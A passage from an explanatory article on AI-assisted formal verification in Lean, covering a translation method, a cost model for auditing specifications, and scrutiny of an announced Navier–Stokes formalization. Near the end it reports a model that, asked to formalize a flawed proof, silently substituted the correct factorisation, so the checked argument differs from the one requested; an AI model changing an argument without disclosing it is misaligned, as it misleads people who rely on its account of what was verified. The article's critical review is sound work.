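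The method also produced a Lean version that is harder to read and about four times as long as the original. Theorem Labs suggests that the models rewrote library definitions because that was easier than reusing them, and that they used long names and awkward constructions to match the Rocq text exactly. A person who wants to know what a theorem means would do better to read the original.

All of this depends on having the textbook in Rocq. If a definition in it were wrong, a correct translation would reproduce the mistake. Rocq-dove couldn't generate a theorem from an English description. Theorem Labs argues that the approach could cover much more than translation, because many changes to software are meant to preserve its existing behaviour. This is plausible for making a program faster or reorganising its code, where the old program can serve as the reference, but the approach can't determine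 what a new feature should do.

### How much does a missed error cost?

Whether auditing is worthwhile depends on how much time it saves, how many more errors get through and how much those errors cost. Suppose that auditing a specification takes 90 minutes less than writing one, but raises the chance of missing an error from 6% to 8%. These numbers are invented. If a missed error costs C hours, auditing adds 0.02 × C hours to the expected cost, so it pays as long as

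0.02 × C < 1.5, or C < 75 hours.

Auditing breaks even when the hours lost to a missed error equal the hours auditing saves divided by the increase in the chance of missing one. If auditing saves 1.5 hours and raises that chance by half a percentage point, it is worthwhile as long as a missed error would waste fewer than 300 hours. If it raises the chance by ten points, the limit falls to 15 hours.

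A team might lose an afternoon to an error in a small internal tool. It could lose weeks to a wrong definition that hundreds of theorems depend on, and easily more than 75 hours to a fault in a cryptographic library. The same team might therefore sensibly audit some specifications and write others by hand.

Writing two versions and proving them equivalent can change the answer. Suppose that auditing takes 1.5 hours, writing by hand takes 3, and doing both takes 4 but leaves only a 1% chance of a missed error. The table shows the total expected hours, including those lost to missed errors.

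| Cost of a missed error | Audit | Write by hand | Two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 75 hours | 7.5 | 7.5 | 4.75 |
| 500 hours | 41.5 | 33 | 9 |

With these numbers, auditing is best up to about 36 hours and two versions are best above that, so writing by hand alone is never the best choice. But the second version helps less if the two authors often misread the request in the same way. If that raised the chance of a missed error from 1% to 5%, auditing would be best up to 75 hours, writing by hand alone from 75 to 100, and two versions only above 100.

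A team would struggle to measure its own error rates, because an experiment would need about 2,500 specifications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 6% and 8%. The CLEVER results also suggest that a model could make fewer mistakes than the team's own authors. In that case, auditing could be both faster and safer, and there would be no break-even point.

### Library statements and new definitions

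The amount of work also depends on whether the needed definitions already exist. Mathlib contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had examined it, well before Alpöge announced his proof. Problems on the Lean AI formalization leaderboard, a public benchmark, should likewise need mostly existing Mathlib definitions, with perhaps a page of additional setup. New problems undergo review before they join the benchmark.

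The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether smooth three-dimensional flow can break down is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems. Clay's official description lists four alternatives, A to D, and proving any one of them solves the problem. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal AI system had proved C and D, and that GPT-6 Astra had then taken 17 hours to formalize and verify the proof in Lean.

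OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the introduction to the Lean code, summarises alternative C as the claim that, for every positive viscosity, there are a smooth starting velocity and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time. A reviewer has to watch for a definition of "solution" that is too strict, because that would make it easier to prove that no solution exists. If no flow could ever satisfy the definition, the theorem would be trivial.

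Clay's version also requires the force to fade at large distances, which the one-sentence summary doesn't mention. Without that condition, a proof could use a force that is equally strong throughout infinite space and pushes neighbouring layers of fluid in opposite directions. Pressure can't cancel such a force, so the fluid's energy would immediately become infinite, and the theorem would have an easy proof unrelated to turbulence or breakdown. The full Lean statement may well include the condition, but a reviewer needs to check that it does.

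OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement who compared the Lean statement with Clay's wording, or how. The code comes with instructions for running Comparator, but if OpenAI also wrote the reference statement, someone else still has to read it.

Reviewers can compare OpenAI's theorem with other versions. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* states all four alternatives in Lean and explains how it represents them. For example, the equations apply from time 0 onwards, so it uses a derivative that ignores negative times. Lean's ordinary derivative at time 0 would depend on what the fluid was doing earlier, which the problem doesn't specify. LeanDojo's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* also states the four alternatives. A proof that OpenAI's theorem implies alternative C in both versions would be good evidence that OpenAI's definitions are right, and would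 probably be much shorter than the original proof.

These references need review as well. LeanDojo acknowledges that a two-dimensional toy model can satisfy its statement of another Millennium problem, about quantum fields. Until September 2026, the statement contained a contradictory assumption, so no theory could satisfy it.

Much of the published scrutiny of OpenAI's result concerns the proof rather than the statement. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but find the 166-page paper very hard to learn from. OpenAI has since set up an independent group of mathematicians to help review and publicise new results.

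Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the Lean code and found that the two prove different intermediate results. In one lemma, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. Elsewhere, the two use different arguments to reach different bounds on a term involving pressure. They accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem and don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they point out that Lean hasn't checked the paper's argument.

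They also show how easily this can happen. They gave ChatGPT a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to write that argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The change doesn't matter to someone who needs only the theorem. But anyone who wants to use an intermediate result from OpenAI's paper should read the corresponding Lean statement first, because the version Lean checked may be weaker.
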